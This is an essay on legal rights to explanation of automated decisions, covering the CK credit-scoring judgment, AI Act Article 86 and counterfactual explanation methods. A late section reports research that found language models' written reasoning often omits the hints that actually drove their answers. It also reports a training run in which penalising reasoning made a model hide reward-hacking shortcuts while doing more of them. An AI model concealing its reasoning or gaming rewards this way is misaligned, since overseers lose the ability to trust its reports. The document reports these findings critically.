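# The case for explanation rights as a first step toward algorithmic accountability

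## What explanation rights grant and why proponents start there

A right to explanation is a person's legal claim to learn how an automated system reached a decision about them. In the European Union, this right rests mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The AI Act of 2024 adds a second version. Some legal scholars and computer scientists treat the right as a first step toward algorithmic accountability, which means making those who build or use a decision-making system answer for its decisions and correct them. Roughly, they reason that people cannot challenge a decision without knowing what went into it, and that enough challenges to individual decisions will lead to scrutiny of the system itself.

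### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused to sign or extend a contract for 10 euros a month with a customer known in the proceedings as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells automated credit assessments, had rated her as not creditworthy enough, and the operator relied on that assessment.

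CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret protected everything beyond what it had already told her. It had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" when calculating her score, a forecast of how she was likely to behave. On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this how the company had calculated the score. The court held that the company had broken the GDPR, or had at least failed to justify withholding more information.

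The ruling was final and enforceable, but Dun & Bradstreet disclosed nothing new to CK after it. She asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to carry it out, and the city refused on the ground that the company had already done its duty. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court of Vienna. The court noticed that the information she had received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, yet the profiling used in the decision had marked her as unable to afford 10 euros a month. The company appears to have explained a different calculation from the one that lost her the contract.

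The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what a proper answer would contain. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data earn the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could check all this. The court agreed that anything less would be insufficient. If nobody can verify an explanation, a company can give a false one and the right is worthless. But the list involved other people's data as well as the company's secrets, and in February 2022 the court referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

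### The provisions and the dispute about them

The questions from Vienna concerned a debate that started before the GDPR began to apply. Articles 13 and 14 require a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to tell people about automated decision-making. Article 13 covers data that the controller collects from the person, and Article 14 covers data that it gets elsewhere. Article 15 lets the data subject, the person whose data the controller uses, ask for the same information. All three articles cover "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

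Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

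An explanation is missing from that list. It turns up in Recital 71, part of the preamble, where the suitable safeguards include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help to interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves. (Article 35, which requires an impact assessment, a documented review of risks and safeguards, before high-risk processing, gives the individual no explanation either.)

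Scholars disagreed about whether these provisions create a right to explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), thought that they effectively would, and told machine learning researchers to prepare for it. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They argued that notices under Articles 13 and 14 go out before any decision is made, so they can only describe how a system works in general, and that Article 15 should mean the same thing because it uses the same words. They also pointed out that legislators had considered making a right to an explanation binding but left it in the recital. On this reading, the regulation grants only a limited right to be informed. They saw this as a shortcoming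 and proposed ways to fix it.

In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued that "meaningful" information has to mean something to the person who receives it. They proposed judging it by whether it helps that person use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining a system is so easy to separate from explaining a decision. Someone who knows how a fixed scoring rule works, and knows their own data, can often work out why they got their score.

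The case against the right was respectable, because legislators who wanted a binding right to explanation could have put it in Article 22, the obvious place, and did not.

### What the 2025 judgment settled

The Court of Justice of the EU nevertheless took the opposite view on 27 February 2025, with reasoning close to that of Selbst and Powles. It compared the language versions of "meaningful", some of which stress usefulness or relevance and others importance or intelligibility, and held that these senses complement each other. It also reasoned that, for a solely automated decision, the main purpose of the information under Article 15 is to let people express their view and contest the outcome, and that those rights would not fully protect anyone who had to use them before understanding the reasons. Drawing on Recital 71, which unlike Article 15 is not binding, the Court concluded that Article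 15(1)(h) confers "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result for the person concerned.

The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in a form that is easy to understand, so that the person can tell which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining it. These requirements are in tension with the expert's list, which was meant to make the score checkable and had the formula as its second item. The Court did not go through the list item by item, but it did address the mismatch in CK's file. She can use the right of access to obtain the profile that the operator actually received, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why that profile differs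 from the result it gave her. The judgment leaves largely unanswered how she could tell whether the new explanation describes the procedure "actually applied".

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A controller that invokes a secret, or the data of third parties, must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

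The existence of the right is therefore no longer in serious doubt. The ruling also applies beyond Austria. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it binds other national courts that face the same issue, although CK's own dispute went back to Vienna for decision.

The right applies only to decisions covered by Article 22, so a controller whose staff genuinely make the final decision can argue that it doesn't apply to them. The Court had already limited this argument in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), where it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it draws strongly on it. That reasoning fits CK's claim against Dun & Bradstreet, which scored her but did not itself refuse her the contract.

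### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's version applies even when a decision is not fully automated. Under *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the right belongs to anyone subject to a decision that a deployer takes based on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, access to essential services and law enforcement, but Article 86 excludes the annex's entry on critical infrastructure.

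The request goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, not to the company that built it. The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A bank whose loan officer signs off on a model's recommendation would have to provide these explanations, even if it could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. A phone company that only buys scores from an agency fits the definition of a deployer less clearly. EU and national law can restrict the right. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, so someone in CK's position would rely on the GDPR first.

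Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, though it is hard to say whether anybody can use it yet. A few weeks before that date, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Article 86 is not in those sections, and the amended timetable, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* reproduces, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and makes no exception for Article 86.

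Article 86 applies only to decisions that rest on a high-risk system. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections of the Act include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Annex III lists such systems, but the list seems insufficient by itself because it takes its legal effect from a classification rule that does not yet apply. One could still argue that the list is enough. Until a court rules on the point or December 2027 arrives, a company that receives an Article 86 request has a decent argument for refusing it.

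Even then, the right to an explanation may not cover older systems. Under Article 111, as amended and set out in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new rules start only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The wording refers to the whole Regulation, so this limit seems to apply to Article 86 too. On that reading, a private lender could use an unchanged 2027 scoring model for years without owing anyone an explanation under the AI Act.

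### The proposed change to Article 22

The GDPR right is firmer, but the provision it depends on is under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. In *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This matters for explanation rights because Article 15 uses Article 22 to define which decisions a controller must explain.

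The other institutions have shown limited enthusiasm for the change. The Council's first compromise draft, from March 2026, appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). WKO's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), from the Austrian Economic Chamber, reports that a joint committee draft in Parliament from June 2026 strengthens the safeguards on automated decisions. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position among the member states' governments on 21 October 2026. The March draft is only weak evidence of what the governments accepted seven months later. Their position is also a negotiating mandate, not law, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German-language news report.

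### From one explanation to the system behind it

Why would someone who wants to oversee whole systems begin with one customer's request for information? The proponents' answer is a chain:

1. A person learns what counted in the decision.
2. They spot an error, or a factor that should not have counted.
3. They contest the decision.
4. Someone with the authority to change it reviews it.
5. The review reaches the system that produced the decision.

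Explanation rights appeal to proponents largely because they let the people affected by a decision check it. Someone reading their own credit file can see at once that an address is ten years out of date or that an unpaid bill belongs to someone with the same name, which an inspector reading a million files would not know. They also have a reason to complain, and they can ask for an explanation without suspecting wrongdoing. If the mistake comes from a rule rather than a typing error, the same rule has probably misjudged other people who never asked. This is how a single complaint is supposed to reveal a fault in the system.

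The law supports the steps unevenly. Article 15 now clearly covers the first step. Article 22 covers contesting and some review, but the human intervention it guarantees comes from the controller, so the first reviewer is likely to work for the company that made the decision. Neither article requires that reviewer to look beyond the individual case. The trade secret procedure in the CK judgment comes closest to a wider review because it can give a public authority access to the inner workings of a scoring system, though only to decide what the applicant may see.

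CK's own case is weak support for explanation rights. After her final, enforceable ruling, she waited five years and four months for the Court to decide what she could ask for, and she was still on the first step throughout. The proceedings concerned only her score. Still, she learned that the explanation she received contradicted the decision, which she could not have learned from a refusal without an explanation.

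The main works on the subject differ on how far explanations can lead toward accountability. Finale Doshi-Velez, Mason Kortz and colleagues, in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), accept that explanations expose errors and help people contest them, but would require one only where the benefit justifies the burden, and they count explanation as one of several tools of accountability. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), think that telling people what would have had to be different can be enough to help them contest a decision, but do not expect such statements to reveal whether a system is fair overall. Margot Kaminski, in *Binary Governance* (2019), wants accountability to extend to the system as a whole, but doubts that individual rights can achieve this alone, so she pairs them with regulation of the companies.

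## When the law should demand an explanation and how to check it

The judgment in CK's case gives her no method for checking Dun & Bradstreet's next explanation. A working group at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society had proposed one eight years earlier in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017). The group asked what kinds of explanation the law already demands of human decision-makers and whether AI systems could supply the same kinds.

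They define an explanation narrowly, as an account that a person can understand of how a decision-maker got from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. A description of how a lender scores applicants in general doesn't qualify. The account must also let an observer tell how much a given input mattered, so it has to answer at least one of these questions:

- What were the main factors? A parent may want to confirm that the court considered the child's interests in a custody case.
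- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This helps where a factor has both proper and improper uses. The working group's example is race in college admissions, which US law still allowed for some purposes in 2017.
- Why did two similar cases come out differently, or two different cases the same? A bank may rely on income, but it shouldn't rely on it heavily for one applicant and lightly for another who looks much the same.

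Dun & Bradstreet's remark about "equal weighting" hardly answered any of them.

### Three conditions for demanding one

Explanations take time that people could spend on other things. Newly graduated doctors explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors mostly do not, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think society generally demands an explanation when three conditions hold.

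The law should demand an explanation only when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it. An investor may well owe a client an explanation for losing the client's money, but owes nobody one for losing their own. Knowing about an error must also be useful, usually because the injured person can get compensation or because the next decision can be better. A casino, for example, gains nothing from learning why a gambler placed a winning bet. Finally, there must be some reason to suspect an error. That reason can come from the inputs (a lender never looked at the credit report), from the result (two apparently identical applicants got different answers) or from the decision-maker's position, as with company directors who could enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense.

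The more serious the injury, the less suspicion is needed to demand an explanation, and strong suspicion can justify a demand over a fairly minor harm.

US civil procedure roughly follows this pattern. A plaintiff must show an injury that the court can remedy and some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant has to answer. The law is much less regular in its details. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must give reasons, so that the defendant can detect and challenge a mistake. Nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a witness, although its verdict may matter just as much to the defendant. One defence is that jurors who had to answer to the public might choose a popular verdict over a legally correct one. Another is that challenges to their reasoning would weaken confidence in trials and slow the courts. A bad verdict can meet all three conditions and still go unexplained. The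 working group accepts that social norms, outside pressure on the decision-maker and some historical accident also shape the law.

The requirement of suspicion fits badly with Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask without suspecting anything. This rule seems better suited to automated scoring, because most wrong refusals look ordinary from outside and applicants need the reasons to see that anything is wrong.

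### How to check an explanation without the formula

Doshi-Velez and colleagues separate explanation from transparency. A legal explanation shows how certain factors influenced the outcome. It doesn't require tracing the bits through a computer, just as explaining a judge's sentence doesn't require tracing the signals through the judge's neurons. A tester can find out how a factor matters by changing the inputs and watching the output. If changing only the applicant's race changes the answer, race played a role, and a court may not need to know more. The company can keep its formula secret, which would have eased the dispute in Vienna.

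The proposal works in four steps:

1. The decision system takes an applicant's data, *x*, and returns a decision, *ŷ*. It can remain a black box.
2. A separate explanation system produces a rule for that applicant which a person can read. The rule takes the same data and returns its own prediction of the decision, *ỹ*.
3. The rule is a local explanation, meaning that it covers the factors that mattered in this one decision. Payment history may explain one refusal and low income the next.
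4. A tester changes the data slightly and compares *ỹ* with *ŷ*. If the two still match, the explanation has counterfactual faithfulness.

The last step matters because people act on the explanations they receive. Someone who learns that they were denied a loan because of low income will expect a different answer after a pay rise. But the rule only has to hold for similar cases. An explanation of how a doctor treated a frail, elderly patient should also apply to a slightly less frail one, but not to a young cancer patient.

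An invented example shows how the count works. A lender's system approves a loan if the applicant's monthly income, minus twice their monthly debt payments, is at least 1,000 euros. An applicant earns 1,900 euros and pays 500 on debts, leaving 900 under this formula, so the lender refuses. The explanation system gives a simpler rule that approval requires an income of at least 2,000 euros. A tester then runs the applicant's file through both the lender's system and the rule, with four incomes and three levels of debt payments. Each cell shows the system's decision first and the rule's prediction second.

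| Debt payments | Income 1,800 | Income 1,900 | Income 2,000 | Income 2,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | refuse / refuse | **approve / refuse** | approve / approve | approve / approve |
| 500 | refuse / refuse | refuse / refuse | approve / approve | approve / approve |
| 550 | refuse / refuse | refuse / refuse | **refuse / approve** | approve / approve |

The explanation matches the actual loan decision in 10 of 12 cases, or 83%. Both mismatches would hurt the applicant. In one, cutting debt payments by 50 euros would have secured the loan, but the explanation did not show this. In the other, an applicant whose income reached 2,000 while their payments rose to 550 would be refused again, even though the explanation had ruled that out.

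Because the test yields a number, a regulator could require explanations to be faithful in a set share of cases, or only in certain contexts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues like this flexibility because it leaves room for complex logic in the few cases that need it. But the number depends heavily on who picks the variations. A lender who varied only income, with debt payments left at 500, would report four matches out of four. The obvious way to reach 12 out of 12 is to state the lender's own formula, which the method was supposed to keep secret. A law that adopted the test would have to specify which inputs the tester varies and by how much, and probably shouldn't leave that choice to the lender.

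### Why a test for discrimination needs sensitive data

Suppose the same lender also marks applicants down for living in certain postcodes, where most people belong to one ethnic minority. The file has no field for ethnicity, so the tester can't switch it. Switching the postcode shows only that the postcode affects the decision. To find out whether it is standing in for ethnicity, the tester needs to know the ethnicity of many applicants.

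An AI system can reconstruct age, gender or social status from data such as shopping records, so withholding a trait from the system doesn't ensure that the trait goes unused. People often assume that it does when the decision-maker is human. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore argue that the law must let companies collect data on any protected trait, but only for testing. Without that restriction, a company might prove that its system ignores race, while a loan officer looks up the applicant's race and combines it with the system's recommendation.

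Some tests are hard to run even with the data. To check whether a face-recognition system discriminates by gender, a tester would need a second face that matches the first in everything except gender. In a lawsuit, the relevant factors also often emerge only after the decision, and nobody can look for stand-ins for age in records that never included age. The working group suggests following existing practice on missing evidence, where a court can draw conclusions against the party that should have kept the record, or the parties can agree on a substitute measure.

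### Explanation, statistics and proof

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare explanation with two other tools. They think the best of the three, when available, is a theoretical guarantee, which is a proof that a system behaves as it should. People trust encryption because of proofs, and they can accept a lottery as fair because it follows a known process, even though no one can fully explain why a particular number came up. But a proof requires a complete formal statement of the problem, which nobody can write for most decisions about people.

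Statistical evidence measures how a system performs overall. It can show that an automatic landing system has fewer incidents than human pilots, or that a lender approves more men than women when other factors are equal. Some kinds of discrimination appear only in aggregate data. However, statistics can't settle whether a particular refusal was wrong, and collecting them may mean waiting until enough people have suffered bad outcomes.

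Explanation suits the remaining cases, where the goals are unclear and the inputs may contain mistakes, such as an out-of-date address. Individual requests for explanation can't be relied on to uncover every fault in a system, because a bias too slight to notice in a single file could go undetected however many requests people make.

### The human standard and what it costs

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that, for now, an AI system should be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a human to explain it. A company then can't avoid giving reasons by handing the decision to software. Developers also don't have to build explanations that nobody needs, such as the working group's example of a toaster that must explain why the bread is ready.

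The same standard requires different preparation for people and for AI systems. A doctor can usually give reasons years later, when a patient sues. A system that deletes its data cannot reproduce its decision, so its designers must plan from the start to store what a later test will need. This engineering costs money, which burdens small companies most. Requiring explanations may also reduce accuracy, if developers reject a better model because no one can summarise it, or if the person in charge discards the best answer for one that is easier to defend. The group thinks society may accept a slightly less accurate loan system in return for being able to verify that it does not discriminate. They had little data on the actual costs and wanted the policy to change as evidence came in.

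### Whether AI escapes human bias and pressure

The paper also credits AI with two advantages over people in explaining decisions. Humans are notoriously bad at reporting why they did something, but an AI system can store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly. The working group therefore concluded that AI does not have the cognitive biases that make human explanations unreliable. The group also thought AI was immune to social pressure, so it saw no need to protect AI from having to give reasons, as the law protects juries.

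The point about records holds up well for a conventional credit score, since a tester can rerun the stored file. It is more complicated for language models, because a lender can now ask one to assess an application and write out its reasons. Those reasons come from the system under examination, not from a separate, tested explanation system.

Researchers check such reasons by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint at some answer in the prompt. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint in 2025. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which reviews the work, the models disclosed the hints they had used in well under 20% of cases, and training that rewarded correct answers raised that rate early on but then stopped helping. *From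 Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also puts the figure below 20%. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

Other results are better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites tests in which three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, though those tests used only hints that invited the model to flatter the user. Faithfulness also depends on the task. Studies reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that the written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often mention a shortcut that takes many steps to work out but frequently omit a simple one. A refusal based on a one-page loan application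 is probably closer to the simple kind, so the model's explanation may leave out the real reason. Newer models may also do better than those of 2025 on the same hints.

An accident at Google makes the claim about social pressure look weaker still. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task) was also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the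 penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the change.

When admissions were penalized in training, the model made fewer of them but continued the misconduct, which resembles what people do under pressure. This was one small run, so we can't infer much from its percentages about any lender's system. But the model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts at the end of the run, so it is worth reading.

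A law that accepted a system's own explanation would create much the same pressure. If a lender faced a fine whenever its model's stated reasons mentioned ethnicity, the easiest response might be to train the model not to mention it, and Google's run suggests that the discrimination could continue anyway. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure actually applied, so the model's explanation should not meet that requirement unless the lender can show that it predicts what the model does.

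*Position* (2026) describes a version of the 2017 test for language models. The tester changes the factors identified as decisive in the written reasoning and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. The tester would need the same version of the model and the same prompt that the lender used, and would have to run each variation several times because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Neither Article 15 of the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act expressly gives an applicant that kind of access, so a court, a regulator or an outside auditor would probably have to run the test.

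## Counterfactual explanations as grounds for contesting a decision

Few rejected loan applicants will get an auditor to test the lender's system. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a kind of explanation that applicants can use on their own. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it rejected the loan because their annual income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000.

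"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" proposes telling people what would have changed a decision, so that they can understand it, contest it, or get a better result next time. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it recorded an income of £30,000 and would have approved the loan at £45,000. An applicant who really earns £46,000 can then dispute the lender's figure. Someone who does earn £30,000 learns that a raise of £2,000 is no reason to apply again.

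The idea of counterfactual explanation comes from philosophers' work on knowledge. One way to find out why people believe something is to ask what would make them stop believing it. Wachter and colleagues mention someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The trust would vanish if the person had another star sign, and this explains the belief even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. A counterfactual likewise describes how a system behaves without claiming that the system is right, so an accurate one can expose a bad reason for a decision.

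### From voluntary offer to legal option

In their paper with Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt maintained their earlier view that the GDPR contains no binding right to explanation. They also doubted that such a right would achieve much, given its narrow scope and the difficulty of explaining complex models. Companies had reasons to resist giving explanations, including the need to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy, and the fear that applicants would game the system.

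A counterfactual avoids most of these problems because it discloses only a few facts about the applicant's own file. It does less to prevent gaming, since it tells people which number to change. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to provide counterfactuals to anyone who asked, after approvals as well as refusals, even if a human took part in the decision or its effects were minor. They called this "an easy first step" and preferred it to waiting years for the courts.

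The courts took years, but the 2025 judgment in CK's case gave counterfactuals a legal use. The Court of Justice said that, for profiling like hers, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how much a change in her data would have altered the result. Counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues had offered in place of a binding right to explanation, may now be a way to satisfy such a right.

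The passage leaves the decision to the Vienna court and does not oblige companies to use counterfactuals. The judgment requires the company to show CK which of her data it used, and one counterfactual about her address would hardly do that if the score also depended on her age and sex. A company that relies on this passage would be safer reporting how the score changes when each item of data varies. But even a single counterfactual makes a prediction that a court can check.

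### How to find the nearest different outcome

Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit known examples. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data. It looks for the changed record *x′* that solves

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where:

- *x* is the applicant's actual record and *x′* is the changed one;
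- *f* is the trained model, so *f*(*x′*) is the score it gives the changed record;
- *y′* is the score the applicant would have needed;
- *d*(*x*, *x′*) is the distance between the two records;
- *λ* sets how heavily the search penalises a score that misses the target.

A program starts from a random guess, finds the best *x′* for the current *λ*, then raises *λ* and solves again until the score is close enough to *y′*. Different starting points can lead to different records, each of which is a possible explanation.

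The applicant can't see inside the model, but the lender needs access to it to search for a counterfactual. The search is quick because the lender can calculate how a small change in each input changes the output. Unless the lender computes the counterfactual immediately, it must also keep a record of the model's state on the day of the decision.

The change a lender suggests depends on how it measures distance. The applicant in the earlier example earns 1,900 euros, pays 500 on debts and falls 100 short under the lender's formula of income minus twice the debt payments. Earning 100 euros more or paying 50 euros less on debts would reverse the refusal. The debt change is smaller in euros, but the lender may instead compare each change with how much applicants typically differ. If their incomes typically lie 400 euros from the median and their debt payments 100, the income change is a quarter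 of the typical gap and the debt change is half, so the lender would tell the applicant to earn more.

Wachter and colleagues suggest the second kind of measure as a starting point:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

For each item *k* in the record, the lender divides the difference between the two values by the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap just described, and then adds up the results. Adding plain differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most items unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

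A counterfactual tells the applicant less than the readable rule that Doshi-Velez and colleagues had in mind, but such a rule can mislead people who need a large change. In an appendix, Wachter and colleagues fit straight lines to an invented score curve around one point and use them to estimate which input would lower the score to −10. One line gives an input whose true score is 91.5, and lines fitted over wider stretches of the curve are no more useful. The counterfactual gives an input that works, 2.15, but doesn't show how the score changes along the way.

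### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on data about US law students. In the 2018 version of their paper, a small neural network predicts first-year grades from a student's race, earlier grade average and score on the law school entrance exam. Even this network has 941 weights, too many to explain to a layperson. Fairness researchers often use this dataset because models trained on it pick up a bias against black students.

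For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues searched for a record that would earn an exactly average prediction. The data code race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the first search, which used unscaled squared differences, returned race values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. To avoid these, they ran the search twice for each student, with race fixed at 0 and then at 1, and kept the nearer result. The table gives the resulting records, first with the unscaled measure and then with the one based on the MAD. Each cell lists grade average, exam score and race.

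| Student | Actual record | Nearest record, unscaled | Nearest record, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1, 39.0, white | 1.5, 38.4, white | 3.1, 34.0, white |
| 2 | 3.7, 48.0, white | −1.6, 45.9, white | 3.7, 32.4, white |
| 3 | 3.3, 28.0, black | 5.3, 28.9, white | 3.3, 33.5, white |
| 4 | 2.4, 28.5, black | 4.8, 29.4, white | 2.4, 35.8, white |
| 5 | 2.7, 18.3, white | 8.4, 20.6, white | 2.7, 34.9, white |

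Nobody has a grade average of 8.4 or −1.6. The unscaled measure treats one grade point as no bigger than one exam point, although grades vary far less, so it moves the grades to absurd values. With scaling, the grades stay put. Student 5 simply learns that an exam score of 34.9 would have brought an average prediction. (Students 1 and 2 were above average, so their scores go down.)

The counterfactuals for both black students change their race because the network would predict better grades for them if they were white. If race had made no difference, leaving it alone would have been a smaller change. The white students' explanations do not mention race, even though the same network scored them. As Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that race affected the decision, but race may still have mattered when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.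 An effect of race does not by itself prove illegal discrimination, since the law sometimes allows a justification.

Student 3 could take this explanation to a lawyer but could not use it to get a better prediction. The search also produced a record with race fixed at "black", which would have given the student something to aim for, but discarded it because it was farther from the student's actual record. The best counterfactual for contesting a decision can differ from the best one for improving the next result.

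The nearest record must also be possible, which is harder to ensure for some kinds of data. On photographs, the same search finds changes that people can barely see but that lead the model to label the picture differently. Engineers already knew these changes as adversarial perturbations, a way to attack image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues thought that counterfactuals needed more research before anyone could rely on them for images.

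### Using a counterfactual in a dispute

Article 16 of the GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data, but Wachter and colleagues noted that it does not oblige a controller to say which records most influenced a decision. Someone with a large file might have to check tens of thousands of items. A counterfactual narrows the search to one or two. The applicant can then ask for the entry itself, because the Court of Justice held in CK's case that the opening words of Article 15(1) give people a right to check their own data, separate from the right to an explanation. If the lender's file lists an income of £30,000 and the applicant's payslips add up to £46,000, a reviewer can settle the matter from the documents.

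Contesting a decision is the most convincing use of counterfactual explanations, although the case for it rests on reasoning rather than empirical evidence. The 2017 paper shows that a computer can produce these explanations, but it does not test whether people who receive them find more errors.

It is less clear what happens after the complaint. Article 22(3) does not specify whether human intervention, a hearing and the right to contest must be provided together. Wachter and colleagues identified four ways a controller might remake the decision.

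| Who makes the new decision | Does an explanation of the old one help? | Do the Article 22(3) rights apply again? |
|---|---|---|
| A person who ignores the algorithm | Hardly | No |
| A person who considers the algorithm's assessment, the applicant's objections or both | Yes | No |
| The algorithm, while a person monitors the data and the processing | Yes | Yes |
| The algorithm alone | Yes | Yes |

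The rights lapse in the first two cases because the new decision is no longer solely automated. An applicant who gets a full human review therefore cannot use Article 22 to challenge its result. Sending the case back to the algorithm alone may be adequate for a simple data error, which someone can fix by correcting the figure and running the file again. Wachter and colleagues leaned towards treating the three rights as separate, partly because some people want a hearing without the cost of a formal challenge.

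In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) complained that regulators had given no meaningful guidance on what the right to contest is or how to implement it. They argued for such a right in the United States too, modelled on due process, the principle that people are owed a fair procedure when someone with power over them makes a decision. It would apply to both private companies and the state. People can't meaningfully challenge a decision if they never hear about it or can't see what went into it, so the procedure needs notice and transparency. It also has to deal with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which can turn a reviewer against the person who challenges that output.

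Kaminski and Urban classify existing procedures by whether they set detailed rules or only a general standard, and by whether they guarantee only a process or also give the person a substantive right. Their examples include US schemes for disputing credit card charges and for removing material from websites over copyright.

Article 22(3) does not say on what grounds a challenge must succeed. This matters little to an applicant whose income the lender got wrong, because few reviewers would defend a wrong number. An applicant who objects that the lender should not consider postcodes at all has a harder time. The counterfactual can show that the postcode counted, but the argument against using it must come from elsewhere, such as discrimination law.

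### What a single counterfactual can miss

Wachter and colleagues concede that large-scale statistics are probably better than explanations of individual decisions at finding systematic bias. They are not sure that explaining single decisions helps with fairness at all, and they cite a study in which models that relied mainly on features people considered fair became slightly more racist and less accurate. The law students' results support the concession, since three of the five would have had no reason to suspect that the network used race.

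The lender's choice among valid counterfactuals is a more serious problem for contestation. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) compares counterfactuals with the "principal reasons" that US credit laws have long required lenders to give. Both highlight some features and withhold others, and the paper finds them far more subjective than they appear. The lender in the euro example could truthfully cite either income or debt. If it also sold debt consolidation loans, it would have a motive to cite debt. An applicant who heard only about debt might never look for an error in the income on file.

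Wachter and colleagues want the lender to provide several varied counterfactuals, chosen by considering what the person can change and which data are sensitive. That would help, but they left the criteria for choosing to future work, so in practice the lender sets them.

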